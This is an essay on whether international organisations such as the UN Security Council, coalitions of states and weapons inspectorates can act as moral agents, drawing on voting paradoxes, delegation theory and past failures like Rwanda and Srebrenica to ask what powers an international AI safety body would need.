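The American philosopher Peter French argued in the 1970s and 1980s that business corporations can be morally responsible in their own right. French borrowed two terms from geology, as the international relations scholar Erskine explains in *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect*. An aggregate is "merely a collection of people", such as strangers on a train. A conglomerate is an organisation whose identity goes beyond those of the people in it. French thought companies are conglomerates because they have an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for recognising which decisions are the company's. One director may vote for a merger to please a friend and another to earn a bonus, but the company's own reason for the merger comes from its procedures and policies.

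The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out a more formal account in *Group Agency* (2011). In their view, an agent has beliefs about the world and goals for changing it, and acts on those goals in light of its beliefs. A group can do this if its members organise themselves so that its beliefs and goals fit together over time. That is hard to achieve by voting, as the next example shows.

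Erskine lists five features that make an institution a moral agent. It needs an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities, and a decision-making structure that can commit it to a policy some or all of its members oppose. It also needs a way to carry out its decisions, continuity over time, and a conception of itself as a unit. Even then, it can have a particular duty only if circumstances allow it to act. She makes this last point about states in *Assigning Responsibilities to Institutional Moral Agents* (2001), contrasting capable states with those that are sovereign only in name.

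Collins sets three conditions that are jointly enough to unite people, or states, in a group agent:

- The members are committed, at least tacitly, to abide by the results of the group's decision procedure.
- The procedure depends on what the members do, but it works differently from the way any one of them decides alone and can produce beliefs and aims that no member has.
- Carrying out the decisions takes actions by members that others can properly attribute to the group.

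She illustrates attribution with a British teacher who doesn't believe in evolution but teaches it because the state has put it in the curriculum. The teaching is his own action, but nobody could explain it without mentioning the state's decision. The members' commitment can have exceptions, as when Britons break the law or states enter reservations when they sign a treaty. A group can still act if it can rely on its members most of the time.

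These conditions are easy to meet. Collins applies them to five friends at the beach who decide by conversation where to have lunch. If each wrongly thinks the others want pizza, they may all go for pizza even though none of them wants it. List and Pettit's account is stricter, because it concentrates on groups with a formal rule for combining members' views and leaves out dictatorships, which Collins includes.

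A moral agent must also be able to consider moral reasons and act on them. Collins argues that a group can do this if its rules let members raise moral reasons when it makes decisions, and if it has at least the minimum resources and structure needed to deliberate about them. She compares a group whose rules shut out moral reasons to a psychopath, rational but amoral. For example, an AI standards body whose members could raise only questions of technical compatibility would be unable to act on concerns about public safety, even if its members were very worried about it.

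### Three states vote on a dangerous system

A group can vote fairly and still end up without a coherent position. Suppose three states run an AI safety body and vote on three statements about a new system.

| | This system is too dangerous | If it is too dangerous, halt it | Halt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State B | Yes | No | No |
| State C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

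Each state's views are consistent. B thinks the system is too dangerous but prefers a milder response, such as a restricted release. C would halt a dangerous system but thinks this one is safe enough. Together, however, they have decided that the system is too dangerous, that they should halt it if it is, and that they should not halt it.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can accept any consistent set of views from the members, give them equal weight, treat every statement in the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. A body that decides by vote has to give up at least one of these features, and each way of doing so leaves its members with less control.

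It could vote on the two premises and let the conclusion follow. It would then halt the system, although two of the three members voted against a halt. Either B or C could prevent this by misrepresenting its views. If B voted against the premise that the system is too dangerous, despite believing it, the premise would fail by two votes to one and the system would go ahead.

The body could instead vote only on the halt and give no reasons. The system would go ahead, as two members want, but the body would have taken no position on whether it is dangerous or on what to do with dangerous systems. Its staff would have nothing to apply to the next case, and developers couldn't tell what they should avoid.

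A third remedy is to treat earlier decisions as binding. If the states first agree that the system is too dangerous, and then that any such system should be halted, they are committed to halting it. If they first reject the halt and then agree that the system is too dangerous, they have to reject the general rule. The same opinions can lead to opposite results depending on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the agenda gains much of the control that the members give up.

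If the body required unanimity, it would adopt none of the statements and none of their opposites, so it would never contradict itself but would decide nothing. Any threshold above two thirds would have the same effect here. The two-thirds majority that the UN General Assembly requires for important questions would be just too low to prevent the contradiction, because exactly two thirds of the members hold each of the three incompatible positions.

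The members could also leave the whole decision to one official and control only her appointment. Or, as List and Pettit suggest, they could take a provisional vote, notice the inconsistency and reconsider, but at least one state would then have to accept something it had rejected.

Deciding by premises can even produce a result that no member wants. Suppose the body halts a system if and only if the system is dangerous, its safeguards are inadequate and a delay would help. State A rejects only the first claim, B only the second and C only the third. Each claim passes by two votes to one, so the body orders a halt that all three states oppose. In a clear sense, the body has a mind of its own, which governments may well find alarming.

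Governments, unlike company directors, can also ignore a vote they have lost. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* uses this fact to explain why so many organisations require unanimity. Suppose a state gains 3 from each vote it wins and loses 2 by complying with each vote it loses. If it wins two votes out of three, it gains about 1.33 per vote on average, so it recovers from one defeat within two further votes. But if the body orders it to halt its leading AI developer, and complying means a loss of 50, it would need 38 further votes to recover. The state might therefore accept majority decisions on testing standards for decades, yet leave the body if ordered to halt its developer.

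### The UN's three main political organs

Collins's conditions give different answers for the General Assembly, the Security Council and the Secretariat, because they have different members and different rules.

Member states are committed to the General Assembly's decisions mainly on the running of the UN itself, such as the budget, elections to other organs and the creation of new bodies. On most other matters the Assembly can only make recommendations, and a government that ignores one breaks no commitment. The Assembly's procedure is clearly distinct from any member's own way of deciding, since a majority can overrule the rest, as it did when it approved the members of the UN's AI panel over American opposition. UN officials who organise the panel's work are carrying out the Assembly's decision, whereas a government that follows an Assembly recommendation on AI safety has usually made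 its own decision to do so. The Assembly therefore looks like an agent when it manages the UN, but much less like one when it addresses the outside world. Its majorities also change from one resolution to the next, and no rule requires the resolutions to be consistent.

Members of the UN have made a much stronger commitment to the Security Council, because in the UN Charter they agreed to carry out its decisions. The Council has fifteen members and needs nine votes to adopt a resolution. Each of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto any resolution that isn't procedural. A permanent member that abstains doesn't block a decision, so the Council can bind states that did not vote for it. Actions taken under its sanctions also meet the condition of attribution. A government that freezes a foreign official's bank account only because the Council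 requires it is in the same position as the teacher who doesn't believe in evolution. The Council has less control over military force. The Charter provides for states to place troops at its disposal by special agreement, but no state has ever made one, so the Council has to ask states to volunteer troops.

The Secretariat, the UN's staff under the Secretary-General, is the part of the UN that most clearly acts as a collective agent. Its members are individual officials who have accepted a chain of command, and the Charter forbids them to take instructions from any government. What they do in their jobs is plainly the Secretariat's action. But states decide its tasks and budget, so it has little power to act on its own initiative. One of its few independent powers is the Secretary-General's right to bring a threat to peace before the Security Council.

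António Guterres, as head of the Secretariat, used that power on 6 December 2023 in response to the war in Gaza. Two days later thirteen members of the Council voted for a ceasefire resolution, but the United States vetoed it. On 12 December the General Assembly called for a ceasefire by 153 votes to 10, but its resolution was not binding.

It is difficult to say what the UN as a whole has decided. Collins describes agents nested inside one another: the US State Department is part of the United States, which is a member of the Security Council, which is part of the UN. Nesting alone does not make the largest group an agent. Under the Charter, the General Assembly may not make a recommendation on a dispute while the Security Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks, but no general procedure combines the organs' separate positions into one. A demand that "the UN" should control advanced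 AI therefore needs to specify which organ should do what.

### Objections from the veto and from dependence on states

The British political theorist Chris Brown is sceptical even of the Security Council. In his 2001 essay *Moral Agency and International Society*, he argues that no body has the legal right to act for international society. In a passage that Collins quotes, he writes that the Council's authorisations come from political judgments based on interest rather than from the moral judgment of a collective body. He adds that, because of the veto, the UN and the Council will often "simply be unable to act".

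Collins agrees that nobody acts for the society of states as a whole, but her reason is that this society is not an agent, and no agent can act on behalf of a non-agent. This last claim seems too strong, since a guardian can act on behalf of a baby. A global organisation could perhaps act for humanity in a similar way, if it had the authority and the means.

Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, objects that international organisations can decide only if their members agree, and can act only if their members "deliver". The international lawyer James Crawford points out that organisations, unlike states, have only the powers that states give them expressly or by implication. Other scholars have found that organisations have little influence even when they take a position. Frances Harbour examined six humanitarian interventions and found none in which states based their decisions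 on an international organisation's evaluation.

The international relations scholar Cornelia Navari suggested in 2003 that international institutions that can't act could be seen as "moral patients". A moral patient is something that others have duties towards but that may have none of its own, such as an infant. After a failure, people would then ask whether states had given the institution what it needed, rather than what the institution did wrong.

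Collins's general reply is that people have the same limitations. A person relies on her later self to carry out today's decision, and her desires sometimes override her moral judgment. Other people raised her, and she can't act in every situation. If limitations like these ruled out moral agency, nobody would be a moral agent. Collins adds that even if organisations face them to a greater degree than individuals do, so do all groups, and a critic who denies that the UN is a moral agent on these grounds may have to say the same of states.

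This is a good answer to Crawford. A company also has only the powers that its founders and the law give it, and it can still cheat its customers. Limited powers restrict what an organisation can be responsible for, but they don't remove its responsibility altogether. International law supports Collins. In 1949, after the murder of the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem, the International Court of Justice held that the UN could bring a claim against a state in its own name. The court reasoned that the UN has the powers it needs for its duties, including powers the Charter doesn't mention. Collins cites Crawford's own book as evidence that international law treats such organisations as agents.

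Her reply to Evans is weaker. A government whose teachers refuse to teach the curriculum can dismiss them and hire others, but the Security Council can't replace the United States if it refuses to carry out a decision. The comparison with later selves doesn't help much either, because a person's later self has no army or parliament. The difference is one of degree, but it is large enough to affect which tasks an organisation can reasonably be given.

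Collins also names three capacities that show organisations guiding states as well as being guided by them. Organisations deliberately provide the meetings and assurances that states need to cooperate. Those that decide by majority, such as the World Health Organization, make decisions themselves. And no single state, however powerful, can be sure of getting the decision it wants. Majority decisions are the best evidence that the organisation itself is an agent. Providing a meeting place mostly shows that the staff are an agent. States' inability to dictate the result is weaker evidence than Collins suggests, because no trader can dictate the price in a large market either, and a market is not an agent.

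### When the rules themselves prevent action

Brown's point about the veto is the hardest to answer because, unlike a person's occasional failures to act, the failures the veto causes can be predicted from the Council's rules. Suppose the Council faces ten crises and fails to act in three. If it fails at random, as a tired or distracted person might, a threatened country has a 70 percent chance of help whoever threatens it. If it fails in the three crises for which a permanent member is responsible, its record is the same, but countries threatened by a permanent member get no help and all the others do.

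People can also work on their weaknesses, but the Council can't remove the veto, because any amendment to the Charter must be ratified by all five permanent members. A permanent member can veto enforcement action against itself, because the Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain only from some votes on peaceful settlement.

This doesn't make the Council incapable of moral agency in Collins's sense. A veto can block a decision, but members may still raise any moral reason, and the Council has the means to discuss it. The veto does limit the duties that others can sensibly assign to the Council. If "ought" implies "can", the Council may have a duty to restrain a small state that builds a dangerous AI system, but it is doubtful that it could have a duty to restrain the United States or China against their will.

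The Council has a better excuse when the United States uses its veto than a lazy person has for not getting up. The United States and the lazy person could both choose differently, and nobody excuses the lazy person for lacking the will. But the state that casts the veto is a separate agent from the Council and can take the blame for its own choice. Blaming the Council as well makes most sense where its other members could have acted without that state's consent, for example by publicising a danger or taking the matter to the General Assembly.

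Erskine reaches a similar but more radical conclusion. In later work she classes the UN with formal organisations that are "at least contingently capable" of deliberating and acting as a body. Erskine (2004), in *Blood on the UN's hands*, describes the UN as a moral agent only with care and some qualification, and asks who should bear its duties when it cannot act. According to Cupać (2025), in *Are international organizations agents in their own right?*, Erskine thinks that a veto replaces the Security Council's majority procedure with a demand for unanimity, and that a unanimous decision doesn't express a will distinct from the members' own. On this view, the Council gains and loses agency depending on how it decides.

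A veto does not seem to remove the Council's agency altogether, though. The Council, with the same members, staff and rules, may fail to act on one conflict in the morning and renew a peacekeeping mission in the afternoon. It seems more natural to describe it as one continuing agent that can deal with some questions and not others, much as a court remains a court when a case falls outside its jurisdiction.

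### Whether an agent must be independent of its members

The argument about the veto depends on the premise that an organisation is an actor only if it can depart from what its members want. Many political scientists accept this premise, so those who defend the agency of international organisations have mostly studied their staff. States delegate tasks to officials, who may then pursue their own aims or develop a distinct professional culture.

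Thomas Gehring and Kevin Urbanski extended the argument in 2023 to organisations in which governments make all the decisions. In their view, such an organisation needs both the capability to act and autonomy to be an actor. It gains the capability to act when states pool resources under its authority, such as a common fund or the power to regulate some activity. Autonomy means that its decisions are more than a compromise between members' preferences. This can come from rules that favour proposals in line with the organisation's purpose, from precedents that shape later decisions, or from experts whose views carry special weight. In *International Organizations as Group Actors*, Gehring also argues that rules and procedures can make an organisation independent without any delegation to staff.

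On this account, agency is a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it case by case. An AI body that controlled a pool of computing time and had to allocate it by published safety criteria would have a good deal of agency, while a summit where leaders announce what each was already planning would have almost none.

Cupać rejects independence as a test of agency. She starts from the Security Council's resolutions, each of which its members write as a series of statements in which the Council itself does something. In 2,431 resolutions from 1949 to 2018, she found 146 different verbs for what the Council does. It "decides" 4,630 times, "requests" 3,585 times and "condemns" 816 times. The resolutions also attribute emotions to it, such as concern, grief and shock. Delegates can't adopt a resolution without describing the Council as if it were a person, so she doubts that this is only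 a figure of speech.

She explains the practice using the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's theory of plural subjects. When John and Alice agree to go shopping together, they make a joint commitment to do it as a body, whether or not each of them privately wants to go. Neither can cancel the commitment alone, and if Alice turns back halfway without a word, John is entitled to an explanation. Cupać argues that states negotiating a resolution are likewise asking each other whether they are ready to commit to certain actions and opinions as the Security Council. Outvoted members are committed too, because they accepted the voting rules beforehand.

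She applies this to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States argued that earlier Council resolutions permitted the war, which she takes as a sign that it knew it could not cancel its commitments alone. The example is not decisive, because a government that wanted to reassure allies and voters would have made the same legal arguments whether or not it felt bound, and the Council's commitments did not stop the invasion.

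Cupać also thinks that the Council is still an agent when a veto blocks a resolution, because the members' basic commitment is in the Charter and the blocked resolution is a failure to honour it. The Council itself can therefore deserve blame for doing nothing, along with the state that cast the veto. This view avoids the odd result that an organisation stops being an agent when it fails.

Cupać seems right that an agent doesn't have to disagree with its members. If all the directors of a company want to close a factory and vote to do so, the company still closes it. But her conditions for agency are so easy to meet that we learn little about what an organisation can do from knowing that it meets them. Gilbert allows people on an island without shops to form a plural subject by committing to go shopping, and Cupać thinks that treaties between two states also create plural subjects. A global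 AI body could be an agent in this sense on the day it opened, with no inspectors and no access to any data centre. People who want a body to restrain powerful states still have good reason to care whether it is independent of its members.

Treating organisations as responsible persons at all also carries a risk. Hoover (2012) argues in *Reconstructing responsibility and moral agency in world politics* that holding somebody responsible is a political act that shapes the agent and serves particular ends. Focusing on the failures of particular agents can draw attention away from the conditions that made those failures likely. Governments that deny an AI body money and access, for example, would benefit if everyone blamed the body for its failures.

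### Coalitions without an organisation

When the UN can't act, a group of states may act without it. Erskine examines these "coalitions of the willing", temporary, self-selected groups of states, and sometimes other organisations, that form to deal with a particular crisis. The UN authorised some, such as the coalition that responded to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, but not others, such as the one that intervened in Kosovo in 1999.

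She concludes that these coalitions are not moral agents. Their members share a purpose and see themselves as a unit, but they have no established procedure that can bind a member to a position it rejects. Instead, the members negotiate, and often one takes the lead. A coalition can't have a duty to respond to a crisis before it exists, and it can't be blamed after it has disbanded. Collins disagrees about some coalitions.

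Each member of a coalition remains responsible, and for more than it would be alone. Erskine adapts an example from the philosopher Virginia Held, in which three passers-by argue over how to free a man from a collapsed building while he bleeds to death. Held argues that even if they can't be blamed for failing to rescue him, they can be blamed for failing to adopt a way of deciding what to do. Erskine thinks this argument applies better to states than to passers-by, because an international crisis often leaves time to organise. If states have compatible interests, are willing to cooperate and can deliberate together, each has a duty to help form a coalition when no better agent is available, and sharing the task does not reduce any state's responsibility.

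Erskine sees coalitions as imperfect substitutes. They may respond faster than the UN, but they are worse at processing information and can't learn from past mistakes as an organisation can. In *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Possibility of Institutional Learning* (2020), she describes learning as change that is deliberate, internal and unforced. A lasting organisation could revise its safety tests after each incident, but a coalition that disbands may have to start again. States that form a coalition in an emergency therefore still have a duty to build or reform a more permanent body.

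Brown thinks coalitions could represent international society better than the UN, depending on their members. He thinks NATO could claim with some plausibility to represent wider international society in Kosovo because its members shared democratic values. The 1990–91 Gulf coalition, which ranged from liberal democracies to Syria, could agree only to restore the previous situation. Similarly, a coalition of democracies formed to govern AI could probably agree on more, but it would leave out China. Including China might limit the coalition to narrow aims, such as keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists.

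Whether a group of states needs the UN's permission to act depends on what it does. *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011) argues that the Security Council is arguably legitimate, but too defective to have exclusive legitimacy over the use of force. Exclusive legitimacy would oblige everyone else to wait for the Council's authorisation. States that only agree to restrain their own AI developers don't need anyone's authorisation, and the states behind the Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier models could begin with such an agreement. For now they are a coalition in Erskine's sense, so anyone who wants them to keep their word has to hold each government to it separately.

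### How much agency an AI body would need

A forum such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance can do its job without being an agent, because the only agent it needs is the staff who organise it. So if nobody stops a dangerous system, people can reasonably blame governments that used the meetings as a substitute for a decision, but not the forum itself.

An expert panel needs to act as a single agent only when it adopts its reports, so its members must accept a procedure for settling the text. The UN's scientific panel has an advantage over the three states in the example because its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. It can say that a system is dangerous without voting on whether to halt it. It can also report that its members disagree, whereas an organisation that has to act must eventually decide. The panel needs governments to supply data, but it doesn't need them to commit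 to obeying its conclusions.

An inspectorate needs far more. It has to apply the same standard to American and Chinese companies over time, reach findings that a company's own government disputes, and rely on its inspectors to follow its instructions rather than their governments'. It would meet Collins's conditions most easily if its staff made the findings, as in the Secretariat, but acting on those findings would be harder.

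States could agree on the rule in advance, let the inspectors judge whether a system is too dangerous, and halt it without another vote if it is. Deciding by premises in this way would give the body a will of its own, but the United States or China might then have to stop a project that its government wanted to continue. Each would probably insist on a veto over the halt, which would leave the body unable to act in the cases that matter most.

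One compromise is to let states veto penalties but not findings of non-compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency works roughly like this. In September 2005 its board found by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, that Iran had failed to comply with its inspection agreement. Russia and China abstained. They had no veto on the board, but they did have one in the Security Council, which would have to approve any binding sanctions. An AI inspectorate built on this model could decide for itself that an American or Chinese system was too dangerous and publish its reasons, but it would need the consent of the government concerned to stop the system.

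## Why international organisations fall short of their mandates

An AI inspectorate with the right to publish its findings could still fail to find anything useful. Its members might give it too few inspectors, its staff might misread what they saw, or a developer might hide the relevant system from them. International organisations have failed in each of these ways, sometimes in several at once.

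### How member states keep control

Political scientists describe states giving an organisation a mandate as delegation. *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (Hawkins, Lake, Nielson and Tierney, 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent that acts on the principal's behalf. The principals are the member states, and the agent is usually the organisation's staff or judges. States delegate because specialists can do some work better than diplomats, or because they want somebody neutral to settle their disputes. In doing so, they accept the risk that the agent does less work than they wanted, which Hawkins and colleagues call shirking, or steers policy towards its own preferences, which they call slippage.

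To limit these risks, states write detailed rules, demand reports, choose who runs the organisation and set up other bodies to check its work. They can also cut its funding or leave. These controls help states correct an organisation that misbehaves, but they also let a state obstruct one that is doing what its mandate requires.

Members usually have to agree before they can change an organisation's instructions. While they disagree, the staff have more freedom to decide for themselves what to do. But a single member can still exert some control on its own, by withholding its dues or, where appointments require consensus, by blocking any appointment.

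The United States shut down the World Trade Organization's court of appeal, the Appellate Body, by blocking appointments, which the organization's rules allowed it to do. The court had seven members, who served four-year terms, and needed three of them to hear a case. The United States blocked the reappointment of a South Korean member in 2016 and every new appointment from 2017. By 11 December 2019 the court had only one member left, whose term ended in November 2020.

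American officials accused the court of exceeding its mandate, which delegation theory calls slippage. They complained that it treated its own rulings as precedents, missed its 90-day deadline and invented limits on anti-dumping duties that the United States had never accepted. Most other members disagreed, and some 130 of them have repeatedly proposed to restart appointments, but the consensus rule lets one state block the proposal. Because the court now has no judges, a government that loses before a first-instance panel can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing to the European Union over its ban on nickel ore exports. The EU, China and others have created a substitute appeals system, but it covers only the members that join, and the United States has not joined.

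Any member could do the same to an AI inspectorate that appointed its chief inspector by consensus, and would be most tempted to do so just after an unwelcome finding.

### The UN's missing money

Large contributors can also weaken an organisation by not paying. *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (The Spokesman-Review, 2026) reports that the United States must pay 22 percent of the UN's regular budget and China 20 percent, under a formula based mainly on national income. The UN collected only 76.7 percent of what members owed for 2025 and ended the year with a record $1.57 billion in unpaid dues. In January 2026, António Guterres warned governments that the organisation could run out of cash by July. *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'* (Massoud, 2026) cites a UN official who put the American debt at more than $4.6 billion, including $2.196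 billion for the regular budget and $1.88 billion for active peacekeeping missions. China was paying in full, although often late in the year.

One of the UN's own budget rules made the shortage worse. The United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026) explains that the organisation had to return unspent money to its members as credits, even money it had never received. If members owe 100 and pay 80, the UN spends the 80 and the rule treats the other 20 as unspent. Members, including those that did not pay, then get a credit of 20 against the next year's dues, which fall to 80. If they again pay four fifths of what they owe, the UN receives 64.

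A General Assembly committee discussed the UN's rule on returning unspent money for weeks in March and put off a decision, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026). On 30 June the Assembly agreed to a four-year trial in which the UN returns unspent money only if it has the cash. Without the change, the UN would have had to return $420 million in January 2027, about 13 percent of its 2026 regular budget, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, compared the reform to getting a damaged boat to the coast for repair.

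The National's *UN member states approve budget reform to ease ‘Kafkaesque’ cash crisis* (2026) reported that the UN had cut more than 3,000 posts, about 21 percent of its workforce. The UN has few alternatives to cutting jobs because it can't borrow from banks and salaries take up about 70 percent of its regular spending. It also reduced peacekeeping spending by 15 percent. Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) blamed the United States, China and other late payers for cuts to human rights and humanitarian work.

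In September 2026 the United States paid the UN $725 million towards its regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping, and China paid $641.4 million towards the regular budget. These payments averted an immediate collapse. But Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) reports that members still owed $1.46 billion for the regular budget, more than 90 percent of it owed by one state, and $4.1 billion for peacekeeping.

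The UN's only automatic penalty for non-payment is that a member about two years behind on its dues loses its vote in the General Assembly. The rule compares a state's debt with its own dues, not with what other states owe. Venezuela lost its vote over a debt of about $38 million, while the United States, which owed the regular budget more than fifty times as much, kept its vote and cast it against the UN's AI panel in February.

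States have even more control over voluntary contributions, which they can reserve for particular projects or stop at any time. Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026) reports that UN agencies such as the FAO depend heavily on voluntary aid and that major donors have been cutting it. If an AI body relied on voluntary contributions, donors might be eager to fund training courses but unwilling to fund inspections. A government can also leave an organisation altogether. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, nearly half of them part of the UN.

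### When an organisation's habits defeat its purpose

Some failures come from within the organisation rather than from its members. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) that international organisations are bureaucracies and can fail as bureaucracies do. Officials deal with a complicated world by sorting events into categories and applying standard rules. The rules make their decisions look impartial, which gives the officials authority. But staff may start to choose goals that fit their procedures, apply one model to countries with very different problems, or grow used to exceptions that once seemed dangerous. If nobody outside corrects them, they can end up working against their organisation's purpose.

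Barnett and Finnemore's *Rules for the World* (2004) applies this theory to the genocide in Rwanda. The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers there to support a peace agreement between the Hutu-led government and mainly Tutsi rebels. On 11 January 1994 their commander, the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire, cabled UN headquarters that an informant had told him of hidden weapons and of orders to register the Tutsi in the capital. The informant suspected that the registration was for their extermination. Dallaire planned to seize the weapons within 36 hours. The UN's peacekeeping department told him that the seizure went beyond his mandate and instructed him to take the information to Rwanda's president, whose own supporters were behind the plan. The genocide began in April and killed about 800,000 people in roughly a hundred days.

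UN officials in New York followed three rules of peacekeeping: act with the consent of the parties, stay impartial, and use force only in self-defence. They had become more cautious after the UN mission in Somalia, where fighters killed eighteen American soldiers in October 1993. When the massacres began in Rwanda in April 1994, the officials took them for a return to civil war. They spent the first weeks seeking a ceasefire, the usual response to a civil war, instead of pressing the Security Council for troops to protect civilians.

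Member states were also unwilling to act, which makes it hard to know how much the officials' habits mattered. Belgium withdrew its soldiers after Rwandan troops murdered ten of them, and on 21 April the Council cut the force to about 270. In May it authorised 5,500 troops, but ten weeks later only about 550 were in Rwanda. An independent inquiry led by Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister, concluded in 1999 that the central failure was a lack of resources and will. The January cable is the best evidence for Barnett and Finnemore's argument, because Dallaire wanted to seize the weapons with the troops he already had.

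An AI inspectorate could develop similar habits. If its staff came to treat completed tests as proof of safety, they might dismiss a warning from a developer's own engineer because the inspection form had no place for it.

### A mandate without the means

The Security Council declared Srebrenica, a besieged town in eastern Bosnia, a "safe area" in April 1993, and added five more places in May. In June it gave UN peacekeepers the task of deterring attacks on all six. The UN's *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999) describes what followed.

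The force commander estimated that he needed about 34,000 more troops to deter attacks by strength. When UN staff presented a similar figure to the resolution's sponsors, Britain's ambassador objected strongly and preferred about 5,000. He suspected that the larger request was an attempt to undermine the idea of safe areas, according to the National Security Archive. At first, none of the sponsors offered any additional troops. The Secretary-General then proposed a "light option" of 7,600, which a later UN report acknowledged was based on what he realistically expected governments to provide. He warned that this force could not guarantee the defence of the safe areas and would rely on the threat of air strikes. The Council accepted the plan, which included no reinforcements for Srebrenica.

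Governments also kept control of the soldiers they had lent. In September 1993 the force commander ordered part of a Nordic battalion into Srebrenica, but the battalion's commander refused on instructions from Sweden. A Dutch unit finally replaced the Canadian troops there in early 1994.

By January 1995 there were about 600 Dutch peacekeepers in the Srebrenica enclave, half of them infantry. Bosnian Serb forces cut off their fuel in February and later stopped soldiers on leave from returning. About 450 remained in July, according to Security Council Report's *Srebrenica Anniversary* (2015). When the Serbs attacked on 6 July, about 150 lightly armed combat troops faced 2,000 soldiers with tanks and artillery. The Dutch commander repeatedly asked for air support, but his superiors did not act on his requests, some of which may never have reached them. The town fell on 11 July, and Serb forces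 then murdered thousands of men and boys.

Kofi Annan, who signed the 1999 report as Secretary-General, had led the peacekeeping department during the war. He criticised member states for lacking the will to confront the attackers, but he also criticised the Secretariat, whose leaders had been reluctant to use air power because they feared reprisals against peacekeepers and did not want to be drawn into the war. Annan wrote that they were wrong to keep stating this reluctance in public, since the Serbs were listening. He traced many of the errors to an attempt to apply the rules of peacekeeping "when there was no peace to keep", which is close to Barnett and Finnemore's explanation for Rwanda. More troops would have made the town safer, but the people in command also had to be willing to use the power they had.

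The UN also had no means of gathering intelligence and relied on governments, which hesitated to share secrets with such an open organisation. The United Nations report says the UN had no advance knowledge of the attack on Srebrenica. But warning alone would not have been enough. The Serbs publicly announced their plans for Žepa, another safe area, and it fell as well.

Governments that give an international organisation an impossible task seldom face legal consequences. *'Failures to protect' in international law* (Nollkaemper, 2015) argues that the law rarely makes an individual bystander state responsible for mass atrocities abroad, and allows states and organisations to pass the blame to each other. A weak mandate can therefore benefit the governments that adopt it by letting them appear to have acted.

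### Three bodies for dangerous weapons

International organisations for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have very different powers and resources. The figures in the table are approximate.

| | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Support unit for the Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 2,500, including fewer than 300 inspectors | 500 | 4 |
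| Yearly budget | Over €400 million, more than a third of it for verification | Over €80 million | $2 million |
| Routine inspections | Declared nuclear material and facilities | Declared military and industrial sites | None |
| Access to undeclared sites | Mainly in states that have accepted an additional protocol | At any member's request | None |

The OPCW has the strongest legal rights of the three. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's council within twelve hours can stop it. No state used this right in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may fear that their accusation will prove false, or that the other state will demand an inspection in return. The OPCW has done better at checking what states declare. In 2023 it finished verifying the destruction of all declared stocks, about 72,000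 tonnes. However, Syria used chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, and inspectors doubted that its declaration was complete.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of its main sponsors, ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after the treaty entered into force in 1975. Negotiators later worked for years on a protocol that would have created an inspectorate, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

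The IAEA learned in Iraq that inspectors can miss a weapons programme if they only check what a state declares. Before 1991 they regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found none missing. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. After the Gulf War the Security Council gave them the power to search anywhere in Iraq, and within months they had uncovered most of the programme, with help from defectors and foreign intelligence services.

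In 1997 the agency's members approved a model for an additional protocol to close this gap. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can visit other locations at 24 hours' notice, sometimes less, and take environmental samples that may reveal secret work. More than 140 states have brought such a protocol into force, but states can choose not to. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily from 2016 and stopped in February 2021.

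Inspectors can use even their existing rights only while the state cooperates. On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran's parliament then suspended cooperation, and the inspectors left the country in early July. The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Inspectors later returned to undamaged sites. Iran also made an agreement on access in September, but declared it void in November when the board demanded answers. At the end of 2025 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites and could not verify what had happened to the uranium.

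The IAEA did much of what its mandate required in Iran. It measured Iran's enriched uranium stockpile for years, reported when Iran limited its access, and told governments what it could no longer verify. But it could not make Iran let inspectors back in.

### Reaching companies through governments

An AI inspectorate would have to deal mainly with private companies, and an organisation of states normally has no direct authority over them. Such an organisation has to ask a government to act, and the government has to pass or enforce a law. Chesterman finds the same limit in the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. In it, states promise to make their own digital laws comply with human rights law, but only "call on" technology companies to respect human rights.

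Chesterman thinks this reflects a shift of power from the public to the private sector. A few companies decide what to build and when to release it, and they control the computing power and cloud services behind frontier AI. They also employ many of the people who understand the technology well enough to regulate it.

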